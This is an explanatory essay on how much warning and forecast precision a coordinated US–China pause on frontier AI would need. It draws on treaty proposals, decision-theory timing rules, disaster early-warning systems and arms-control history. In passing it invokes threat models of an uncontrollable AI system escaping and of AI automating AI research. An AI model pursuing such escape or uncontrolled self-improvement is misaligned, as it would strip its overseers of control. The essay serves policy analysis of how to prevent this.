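# How much warning and how precise a forecast a coordinated AI pause would need

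## What a coordinated pause is and what counts as warning

A coordinated pause on frontier AI is a halt to frontier capability development that several companies or states observe together, each on condition that the others do. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build, most of them in the United States and China. People who want such a pause, or at least the option of one, worry that these companies will build systems nobody can control, or systems that rival states would go to war over. A pause takes time, because governments and companies have to notice a danger, agree that it is one, stop a large industry and verify that it has stopped. If that takes a year, a warning six months ahead comes too late. The case for relying on a pause therefore depends partly on politics and partly on how far ahead anyone can foresee AI capabilities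 and how precisely they can predict when those capabilities will arrive.

### What stops and what carries on

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a halt might work as a treaty between the United States and China that other countries would later join. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The treaty would mainly work by capping the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted. The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about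 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, set a threshold ten times higher than the cap, at 10²⁵ FLOP, as one of its tests for whether a model is more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. About thirty models had already passed even that threshold by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft.

A cap on training computation is not enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation a given capability requires falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would therefore fit under the cap in about two years at the slow end of that range, and in about seven months at the fast end. For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and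 better AI chips. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months, but concedes that enforcing it could be difficult.

Much AI work would continue during a coordinated pause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capability research but could keep serving their existing models. The MIRI draft explicitly allows narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. Safety research would also continue, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan attributes much of the benefit of a pause to it. Gan distinguishes the risk of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown from the risk of having a model of a given strength in use. A pause removes the training risk immediately, while the risk from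 use stays at the level where development stopped and then falls as safety researchers learn more.

It is hardest to decide whether a pause should cover companies' internal use of their own new models. A company can finish training a model, never release it, and use it for AI research. A pause that covered only training and public release would still allow this, although such a model could improve AI methods just by running. Barnett would let existing models run freely because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of a dangerous system includes one that substantially helps to build dangerous successors, and by late 2026 the exemption seemed harder to justify. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical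 rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. To address this, a pause would have to cover some internal use, and inspectors would then need to see what work the chips were doing.

### One company, one country, or rivals together

A single company can pause fastest because it doesn't have to negotiate with anyone, but its pause also achieves the least because its competitors carry on. PauseAI doubts that any company or country would risk its advantage for long while others kept going.

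A single country that pauses does better for a while. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause in the United States alone might give it about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan uses twelve months for a follower that starts six months behind, because a follower progresses partly by copying the leader and has less and less to copy once the leader stops. In Gan's model, copying at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. None of these figures is measured. Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% is the value that makes the model fit them. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a country that pauses alone probably keeps its lead somewhat longer than the initial gap suggests, and then loses it.

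When rivals pause together, neither falls behind the other, and under Gan's assumptions both are better off. But each has a reason to keep developing AI in secret, so a joint pause needs inspection, unlike a company's private decision to pause. Countries that haven't joined can also continue. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up with a paused United States and China, likely in a couple of years.

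These arrangements can follow one another. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that the United States might halt domestic AI development first and use its lead to negotiate. In their view, this sacrifice would show other governments that it takes the risk seriously. If the lead is small or absent, they think China would have to stop at the same time. They also distinguish a short-term pause of months to years from a long-term moratorium of years or decades, because the mechanisms needed for a moratorium will not be ready when a pause begins.

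### From warning to halt

A town on a river might need twelve hours to respond to a flood warning: one to interpret the gauges, three to decide what to do, and eight to move everyone out. Those twelve hours are the decision lag, the time from a warning to the moment a measure takes effect. Lead time is the time from the warning to the flood. Everyone gets out only if the lead time is at least as long as the decision lag. With eight hours of lead time, the flood would arrive halfway through the eight hours needed to move people.

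Suppose the hydrologists can only say that the flood will arrive between Tuesday noon and Thursday noon. Their forecast precision is 48 hours. For an AI milestone, forecast precision is the number of months between the date by which a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival and the date by which the forecaster gives 90%. The council can also settle its three-hour argument beforehand by agreeing that everyone leaves as soon as the upstream gauge reads four metres. The gauge reading is then a trigger, a measurement the parties choose in advance that starts the response when it reaches a set value. If the council sets the trigger at three metres, the town will sometimes evacuate when no flood comes, and people may be slower to leave after such a false alarm.

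For an AI pause the path from warning to halt has six steps.

1. Measure. Someone has to observe what AI systems can do, and often enough. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They add that the companies themselves are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research.
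2. Interpret. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.
3. Decide. Some authority must choose to act and accept the cost of being wrong. Barnett and Scher leave open who that should be and how many false alarms would be tolerable.
4. Agree. Rival governments must settle terms. In the path that MIRI sketches, they begin with a promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, move on to secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits on training.
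5. Carry out. Companies stop their runs, and states gather up the chips. Under the MIRI draft, any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) has to move into a monitored facility.
6. Verify. Each side checks the other. The MIRI draft provides for inspections at short notice, and a state has five days to answer an inquiry.

Governments could do much of this before any warning comes. Barnett and Scher chiefly ask states to build the legal and technical means to halt, which they call an Off Switch, whether or not anyone yet wants to use it. They expect that building the Off Switch from nothing would alone take months or more. An agreement already in force would cut the lag a great deal. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body could pause a monitored training run if it found something alarming, and its director could change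 the key thresholds for up to thirty days before the member governments had to approve. The decision lag therefore depends on how many of the six steps remain when the warning arrives.

### Forecasts and indicators

A forecast is a probability distribution over dates, such as the hydrologists' estimate of when the river in the town will crest. An indicator is a measurement of the present, such as the reading on the river gauge.

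Forecasts of the same event can differ greatly in width. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a distribution for the arrival of AI that could take over a leading company's coding, assuming that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same basic model, but Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 39 months apart, while Lifland's were 520 months apart, or more than 43 years.

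Their favourite indicator is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2. An uplift of 1 would mean no speed-up, so the calculation uses the excess over 1, which here is 1. He expects this excess to double every five months and AI to take over coding when uplift reaches 20, an excess of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

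People also disagree about the starting value. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. If the rest of Kokotajlo's numbers stay the same, starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, while starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027, about twenty months earlier.

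Still, an indicator has an advantage over a probability as a trigger, because both sides can observe it. Sarma and colleagues tie their suggested triggers to observable events, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Their triggers would prompt a revision of planning assumptions, though, and a trigger for a pause would need firmer consequences.

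However, a gauge's lead time is limited by how far upstream it is. A gauge on the town bridge can be perfectly accurate and still be useless for an evacuation, because the flood has already reached the town when the gauge registers it.

### The milestones that forecasters use

The AI Futures Project dates progress by several milestones, three of which matter most for a pause. With the first, the Automated Coder, a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With the second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers working without AI. The second differs from the first mostly in what the forecasters call research taste, the judgement used to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The third, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than top human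 experts at virtually all tasks. The takeoff period is the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses numerical thresholds to make these milestones less a matter of opinion. An Automated Coder must match a company's whole human coding staff while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A top-expert-dominating AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Nobody could run those tests directly, so people might argue about whether a milestone had been reached even after the fact.

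None of the three milestones is itself a catastrophe. They matter because a halt gets harder to enforce as AI passes them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, whereas running the finished model takes only a few. Barnett adds that no state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a model, and that restrictions on human researchers become much less effective once AI can do the research. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to come before any AI can automate AI research. In terms of these milestones, that means before the Superhuman AI Researcher and preferably before the Automated Coder.

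Some who favour a pause would pause later. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan examines, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 but pause only in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts and the two earlier milestones have passed. A world that expected a Superhuman AI Researcher within a year or two would not have the six years that Plan A assumes between the agreement and the pause.

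In December 2026 no coordinated pause is in force. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), and in November their leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in major military AI decisions (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither agreement limits training. Lifland and colleagues, who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slowdown but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

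## How a delay becomes a requirement on the forecast

When the river town's hydrologists can only give a range of times for the flood, the council must decide which time to prepare for. If it picks the earliest, people will probably sit in a school gym longer than necessary. If it picks the middle, there is an even chance that the water arrives before the town is ready. Governments planning a coordinated pause face the same choice. Decision theory gives a fairly simple answer, which depends on the decision lag, the width of the forecast and how much worse it is to be late than early.

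### Choosing the date

Let T be the unknown date on which AI would reach some dangerous milestone if nobody paused, and let x be the date the pause takes effect. If x is before T, the pause starts too early, and the world gives up months of AI progress that would have been safe. Let a be the loss from each of those months. If x is after T, the pause starts too late, and each month of lateness adds a loss of b.

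Now imagine putting the pause off by one more month. If the milestone is still ahead, this saves a. If the milestone has already passed, it costs b. Write F(x) for the probability that the milestone has arrived by date x. The expected saving from another month's wait is a × (1 − F(x)), and the expected cost is b × F(x). At first F(x) is tiny and waiting pays. It stops paying when the two are equal:

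a × (1 − F(x)) = b × F(x), which gives F(x) = a / (a + b).

The pause should therefore take effect on the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a probability of a/(a + b). If pausing a month late is nine times as bad as pausing a month early, that probability is one in ten, and the date is the forecast's 10th percentile. A pause takes effect only after the decision lag, L, so governments have to launch it L months before that date.

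Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the same result for anyone who buys protection in advance, when the cost of protection and the loss without it both rise linearly. Its examples include electricity traders deciding how much renewable power to bid into a market.

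### A worked example

Suppose the median forecast puts the milestone 24 months from now, and the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 12 months. Suppose also that being late is nine times as bad as being early, so the pause should take effect at the forecast's 10th percentile. The 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the median, or about 15 months earlier, so the pause should take effect 8.6 months from now. With a lag of 18 months between launch and effect, the launch should have happened about nine months ago. The table shows how the launch date changes with a narrower forecast or a shorter lag.

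| Standard deviation of the forecast | Forecast precision (10th to 90th percentile) | Decision lag | When the pause should take effect | When to launch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 31 months | 18 months | 8.6 months from now | 9.4 months ago |
| 4 months | 10 months | 18 months | 18.9 months from now | 0.9 months from now |
| 12 months | 31 months | 1 month | 8.6 months from now | 7.6 months from now |

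Governments in the first row have already missed the right launch date. Their best option is to launch today, since each month of waiting raises the expected cost. The pause then takes effect in month 18, with a 31% chance that the milestone arrives first, compared with the 10% they would have accepted.

The same arithmetic in reverse gives the precision that a forecast needs. When b is nine times a and the forecast is symmetric, the pause should take effect half the forecast's width before the median. The launch date is still ahead only if W is less than 2 × (M − L), where W is the forecast's width, M is the time to the median and L is the lag. With a median 24 months away and an 18-month lag, the forecast can be at most 12 months wide. With a 12-month lag it can be 24 months wide, with a 6-month lag 36, and with a one-month lag 46. Each month that governments cut from the lag allows a forecast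 two months wider. If they can't narrow a 31-month forecast or shorten an 18-month lag, they have to launch while the median is still about 33 months away.

These dates depend heavily on the ratio of b to a. If being early and being late are equally bad, the pause should take effect at the median however wide the forecast is, and with an 18-month lag the launch can wait six months. If lateness is 99 times as bad, the pause should take effect at the 1st percentile, which means the launch should have happened 22 months ago under the wide forecast and three months ago under the narrow one. Someone who thinks earliness is nine times as bad as lateness would aim for the 90th percentile, so a wider forecast would lead them to launch later.

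Precision can also mislead when a forecast is lopsided. Moving the 90th percentile from 2035 to 2070 makes a forecast much less precise, but it doesn't change the launch date if the 10th percentile stays the same. Lifland's 520-month range and Kokotajlo's 39-month range would imply the same launch date if their 10th percentiles matched. For anyone who mainly fears being late, the early side of the distribution matters much more than the late side.

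### If any lateness is fatal

Harm that grows by b every month suits a danger that builds up gradually. Many people who want a pause fear something more abrupt. If an uncontrollable system escapes, a pause that comes a week late may be as useless as one that comes a year late. Suppose, then, that a late pause does a fixed amount of harm, K, however late it is. Putting the pause off by a month still saves a if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of that month, but now does K of harm if it has. So governments should have the pause in effect once the chance that the milestone arrives in the coming month, given that it hasn't arrived yet, rises to a/K.

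That conditional chance is the hazard rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses it to model an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, that the loss happens within that year. Gan studies a ceiling on the monthly hazard, close to the 1% per company that the AI Futures Project offers as an example. If the milestone itself is the catastrophe, someone who sets the threshold at 1% a month is judging it to be as bad as 100 months of unnecessary pausing. Someone who thinks it is as bad as 10,000 months should pause at 0.01% a month.

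In the worked example, the hazard under the wide forecast reaches 1% about five months from now. With an 18-month lag, governments should have launched 13 months ago. Under the narrow forecast, the hazard stays below 1% until month 15, so the launch is overdue by two or three months. The narrow forecast was just good enough when the harm from lateness grew a little each month, but it isn't good enough here. As Gan points out, a late pause can't undo the risk from a month in which the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling.

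Under the hazard rule, a forecast can be so vague that its hazard never reaches the threshold. If forecasters give the milestone a steady 0.5% chance each month, a 1% threshold never triggers a pause, even though the milestone is more likely than not to arrive within twelve years.

### If nobody knows how long the pause will take

Nobody would know in advance that a treaty takes 18 months. Governments have to estimate T − L, the last date on which a launch would still be in time, and both T and L are uncertain. If the errors in the two are unrelated, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add.

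Suppose the lag averages 18 months with a standard deviation of 6. Under the wide forecast, the combined standard deviation is √(12² + 6²), or 13.4 months, and the launch date moves from nine months ago to eleven months ago. Under the narrow forecast, it is √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 months, and the launch date moves from one month ahead to three months ago. Even a perfect forecast of the milestone would leave the lag's standard deviation of 6 months, and the launch would still have been due almost two months ago. Cutting the forecast's standard deviation from 12 months to 4 therefore gains eight months, but cutting it from 4 to zero gains only another month and a half. Once the forecast is about as precise as the estimate of the lag, governments would do better to work on the lag, for instance by settling terms in advance.

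The two errors could well be related. If governments negotiate faster when the danger looks close, an early milestone goes with a short lag, and the combined uncertainty shrinks. If a close race makes each side less willing to stop, an early milestone goes with a long lag, and the combined uncertainty grows.

### Which forecast counts, and whether to wait for a better one

Forecasts usually improve as the event gets closer, but governments can only use the forecast they have on the day they launch. With an 18-month lag, the relevant error is the forecast's error 18 months before the milestone. A forecast that became accurate to within a week only a month before the milestone would come too late for a treaty that takes a year and a half.

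People who prepare for storms and droughts also face this problem. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) surveyed 28 of them and interviewed six. It uses the term "anticipation gap" for cases where an action takes longer than the warning a confident forecast gives. An agency can close the gap by acting faster, by accepting a less confident forecast and more false alarms, or by getting a better forecast. Until recently, most tropical cyclones fell into this gap because they often leave only two or three days to act. Agencies gained a short window for action by speeding up their procedures.

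Waiting for a better forecast can still be the right choice. Suppose that new evidence in six months will cut the forecast's standard deviation from 12 months to 4, although nobody can tell yet which way it will move the median. With a one-month lag, waiting does no harm, because the launch wasn't due for almost eight months. The better forecast reduces the expected loss from bad timing from about 21 months of unnecessary pause to about 10. With an 18-month lag, the same evidence comes too late to be worth waiting for, because the expected loss is about 30 months if governments launch today and about 46 if they wait.

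Governments can start negotiating today without committing to a halt, and stop if new evidence is reassuring. Thompson and Gibbins suggest using low-confidence triggers for cheap measures that nobody will much regret. On that principle, governments could draft a treaty or register chips on much weaker evidence than they would need to shut down training runs.

### Yes-or-no warnings

The milestone discussed so far is certain to arrive eventually. Often a government gets only a cruder warning, which either goes off or doesn't, about a danger that may never come. Suppose protection costs C whether or not disaster strikes, and an unprotected disaster costs D. If the probability of disaster is p, doing nothing costs p × D on average, so protection is worthwhile whenever p is greater than C/D. If a pause costs a fiftieth of the loss it would prevent, any chance of disaster above 2% justifies it.

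*GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting with machine learning, credits this cost-loss rule to a 1952 work by Thompson and uses it to score forecasts. A forecast scores 0 if it leads to decisions no better than those based on long-run frequencies alone, and 1 if it is as useful as a perfect forecast. The score depends on the user's ratio of C to D, so the same forecast can be valuable to one government and nearly worthless to another.

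Applying the rule to a warning system requires counting how often its warnings come true. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) sorts outcomes into hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. The hit rate is the share of disasters that followed a warning, and the correct alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were followed by a disaster. During a trial of rainfall alerts in England and Wales, floods followed 9 of 36 advisories in the areas studied, a correct alarm ratio of 25%. Acting on every advisory would have paid only if the action prevented losses of more than four times its cost.

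The 2015 paper also allows for an extra cost of acting in vain, such as lost credibility. If this extra cost is as large as the cost of the action, the multiple in the British example rises from four to seven. British emergency responders were more demanding, saying that if fewer than 70% of alarms were correct, the only feasible response was to raise awareness.

Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more disasters but produces more false alarms. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, modelled the paths of Atlantic storms and how long cities need to evacuate. Officials who want at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places.

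The worked example has the same 10% tolerance for lateness. If governments launched on time under the wide forecast, the pause would have a 61% chance of taking effect more than a year before the milestone, compared with about 4% under the narrow forecast. Governments that act on a wide forecast can therefore expect people to accuse them of raising a false alarm, even if they have done everything right.

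A shorter lag also helps because it lets officials decide later, with a better forecast. Regnier estimated that cutting the time needed for decisions from 72 to 48 hours could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs for major population centres. A later study, *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020), used National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, for some regions that need two to three days' notice, each six hours cut from that requirement can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

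### How aid agencies match actions to forecasts

A warning can come early enough and still achieve nothing. The 2011 famine in southern Somalia followed eleven months of warnings, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recount that donors had funded only 47% of the humanitarian appeal during several of the most urgent months. Within two months of the famine declaration, funding exceeded the original request. Donors disliked paying for something that might not happen, agencies argued over strategy, and nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the warnings.

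Their remedy, forecast-based financing, is to settle all of this beforehand. An agency chooses the action, the forecast probability that triggers it and the person responsible, and puts the money in a fund. The approach has since spread widely. In 2025 agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

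*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) explains how the Uganda Red Cross set up one of the first of these systems, for floods in north-eastern Uganda. The staff started from the actions and worked out how long each would take. Handing out water containers and chlorine tablets takes four days, and so does digging drainage trenches. Moving food to storage on high ground takes seven. Each action then got a forecast with exactly that lead time. The four-day figure assumes that the Red Cross does some of the buying and training at the start of the flood season, so the staff had already shortened the lag as far as they could.

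They then asked disaster managers how often they would be willing to act in vain. The managers said about half the time for these three actions. For evacuation, around a quarter of them would not accept a single false alarm, and the team dropped it from the plan. A pause on frontier AI is probably more like the evacuation than the chlorine tablets. Its costs are high and public, and officials who called one in vain might not be able to call another.

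The Ugandan system can also cope with imprecise dates. Chlorine tablets last for 30 days, so the team counts a forecast as a hit if the flood comes any time in the month after the handout. A pause also has a limited life, since an agreement might hold for two years and then collapse. But a pause that works holds development where it is, whereas the tablets don't delay the flood. If companies stop 15 months short of the milestone and resume two years later, they still have roughly 15 months to go, or less if research or chip production continued in the meantime.

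Even for floods there was little data. The area had one river gauge, and only 2,014 days of its readings overlapped with the forecasts. By resampling those days 10,000 times, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues estimated the chance that the system would act in vain more than half the time, which its rules did not allow. Raising the trigger from a forecast probability of 30% to 70% only lowered that chance from 24% to 18%, because there had been so few floods to learn from. The system made its first payout in November 2015, and one of the project areas reported flooding afterwards.

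### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation needs values for a and b, but people disagree about both, and more forecasting would not settle the disagreement. Two governments could accept the same forecast and lag and still want launch dates years apart, because one fears a lost decade of medical progress and the other fears extinction.

The value of a isn't fixed either. Safety researchers may need the months of pause that look wasted, in which case pausing early does less harm than it seems to, or none. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, getting the most advanced model under the ceiling takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take at least 34 months, more than the 30 that the scenario allows for the whole of development. The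 timing of the pause matters too, since researchers may learn more from studying more capable models. Gan cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one.

The method also works poorly when the loss is irreversible. If K stands for human extinction and someone gives it an enormous value, a/K is practically zero and the rule calls for a pause however small the hazard. The date then depends entirely on the value chosen for K. A pause could also do permanent harm, for example by becoming a ban that nobody can lift, and a cost of a per month leaves this out.

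The calculation also assumes that the forecast's probabilities are right. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish two ways a forecast can fail its users. An improbable outcome can happen even though the probabilities were right, or the probabilities can be wrong. An insurer with many contracts can average out its losses from improbable outcomes, and can correct wrong probabilities by revising its model as events come in. A village that floods can do neither, and in an AI pause the whole world is in the village's position. If the forecasters' 10th percentile is really their 30th, governments that follow the rule will be late three times as often as they intended, and they won't have a series of earlier AI takeoffs from which to learn of the error.

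Finally, the date T can move in response to the warning. An 18-month lag gives every company 18 months' notice of a halt. If the companies respond by working 25% faster, a milestone that was 24 months away arrives in about 19, barely a month after the pause takes effect. They might also slow down in response, which would make a sound forecast look like a false alarm. River forecasters can check their forecasts because a flood comes whether or not the town has evacuated. But if a pause works, the milestone doesn't arrive, and nobody can tell afterwards whether it would have. Governments would then struggle to compile the count of hits and false alarms that the Uganda Red Cross used to set its triggers.

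## How long an international agreement takes

The worked example assumed that a pause would take effect 18 months after governments launched it. A treaty would probably take longer. Of the six treaties in the table below, the fastest took almost 21 months from the start of talks to entry into force, and one has never entered into force.

People who want an AI treaty usually model it on arms control. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) uses past arms control agreements as analogies for the ban that MIRI proposes. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the only environmental treaty here.

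| Treaty | First warning | Talks began | Signed | In force | Months of talks | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban (all nuclear tests except underground) | March 1954: fallout from an American test in the Pacific | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 57 | 2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | October 1958: Irish proposal at the United Nations | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 34 | 20 |
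| INF Treaty (American and Soviet medium-range missiles) | October 1977: West German chancellor's speech about Soviet missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 72 | 6 |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974: first paper on damage to the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9½ | 15½ |
| 1996 test ban (all nuclear tests) | March 1954: as for the 1963 ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Never | 32 | – |
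| New START (American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons) | December 1994: expiry date of the previous treaty fixed | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 | 10 |

The dates of first warning are debatable, but moving them by a year or two would make little difference. In every case, at least four years passed between the warning and the talks. The five treaties that entered into force did so 9.5 to 16 years after the warning.

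New START shows that a precise forecast doesn't guarantee an agreement on time. The United States and Russia had known for fifteen years that its predecessor, START I, would expire on 5 December 2009, but they signed the replacement four months late. They stopped inspecting each other's bases for about sixteen months. The gap did little harm because neither side was about to build a decisive new weapon.

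The table also makes treaty-making look easier than it is, because it leaves out negotiations that never produced a text. In 1995, the United Nations' disarmament conference agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on making fissile material for weapons, but three decades later there is still no such treaty.

### Why some talks were short

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been meeting in Geneva for almost five years before they settled the text of the 1963 test ban in Moscow between 15 and 25 July. Their main dispute was over inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In Moscow they left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections.

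The Montreal Protocol also took years to prepare. Governments had been discussing the ozone layer since 1982, and in 1985 they signed a framework convention that committed them to cooperate without limiting any chemical. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986. Even so, the protocol began with a freeze on consumption in mid-1989 and gave countries about nine more years to halve it.

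In the INF talks, the United States proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, and talks resumed in 1985 under a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States also limit its missile defence programme. The two sides signed a treaty within ten months, on roughly the terms the United States had first offered.

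New START needed only eleven months of talks because its negotiators could reuse the definitions and inspection rules of START I. An AI treaty would have no such predecessor. The MIRI draft reuses clauses from the Chemical Weapons Convention and several nuclear treaties, which would save some drafting. Countries would still have to bargain over the terms, and the United States and China have never concluded a bilateral nuclear arms control treaty.

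Short negotiations generally came at the end of longer ones, or after both sides had given up on resolving the hardest question. For AI, this suggests that talks which look fruitless today could still shorten a later negotiation by years. It also suggests that a fast treaty would leave something out, most likely research, because satellites can't photograph it.

### Ratification

Signing a treaty doesn't usually bring it into force. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must first consent. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban seven weeks after it was signed, and only two other countries had to ratify it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after that treaty was signed, and the Senate put off its vote until the following March.

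The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries have all ratified it, so any of them can block it indefinitely. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it. An AI treaty would avoid giving so many countries a veto if it took effect as soon as the United States and China had ratified it, with others joining later.

Governments can also follow an agreement without ratifying it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, and both said they would respect its limits although the U.S. Senate never approved it. In 1986 the United States announced it would no longer be bound by them. A U.S. president can also make an executive agreement, which doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Avoiding that vote could remove most of the two to twenty months in the table's last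 column, but the next president could drop the agreement just as easily.

### The test moratorium and the missile crisis

The nuclear powers had stopped testing long before they had a treaty. They arranged the halt in ten weeks, without inspectors. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the opening of the Geneva talks, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain joined the offer. The last American test before the halt took place on 30 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped too.

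But each side could see the halt coming, and the United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before it began. The AI companies in the earlier calculation responded in the same way when they heard a pause was coming.

The moratorium lasted 34 months. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It had evidently prepared during the moratorium, since it carried out more than fifty tests in about two months. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing. An informal AI pause could end this way, with only one side ready to restart.

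The agreement that ended the Cuban missile crisis came even faster. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. About fifteen advisers handled the American side.

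In September 2026, some advocates of a joint US-Chinese AI slowdown argued that a deal made in a crisis is a better guide than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They expect an alarmed president to call the heads of the AI companies and the national security staff to an emergency meeting. Officials would then have only weeks to decide whether to slow down, how to keep the lead over China, and what to offer Beijing. The advocates expect this to produce a rough interim deal, which officials would check with the spies, satellites, inspectors and export records they already have. Officials would use the time the deal buys to design a sturdier one.

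On this view, much of today's work on elaborate verification methods can wait. Perhaps a hundred people now work seriously on verifying AI agreements, and after an interim deal governments might pay for ten thousand or more. On the first day, the president will need a short list of checks that inspectors could start using at once, and people who know how to negotiate with China.

Other supporters of a pause have objected. Some doubt that there is more than a few weeks of preparation to do, and think the harder problem is getting anyone with enough power to call the meeting. Some defend the technical research, at least where it could yield a working prototype soon after a deal. Some think pausing straight away would be simpler than agreeing to pause later at exactly the right moment.

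The missile crisis supports only part of the argument. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and Khrushchev knew they were there. Evidence that an AI system is about to become uncontrollable would probably be easier to dispute. The deal was also narrow, since neither leader had to limit the rest of his arsenal. And the thirteen days don't include the time it took to carry out the deal. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so American aircraft and ships checked the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet vessels. Kennedy lifted the naval blockade only on 20 November, five weeks after the first meeting. Even those five weeks leave out some of the warning, because the director of the CIA had suspected since August that the missiles were on their way.

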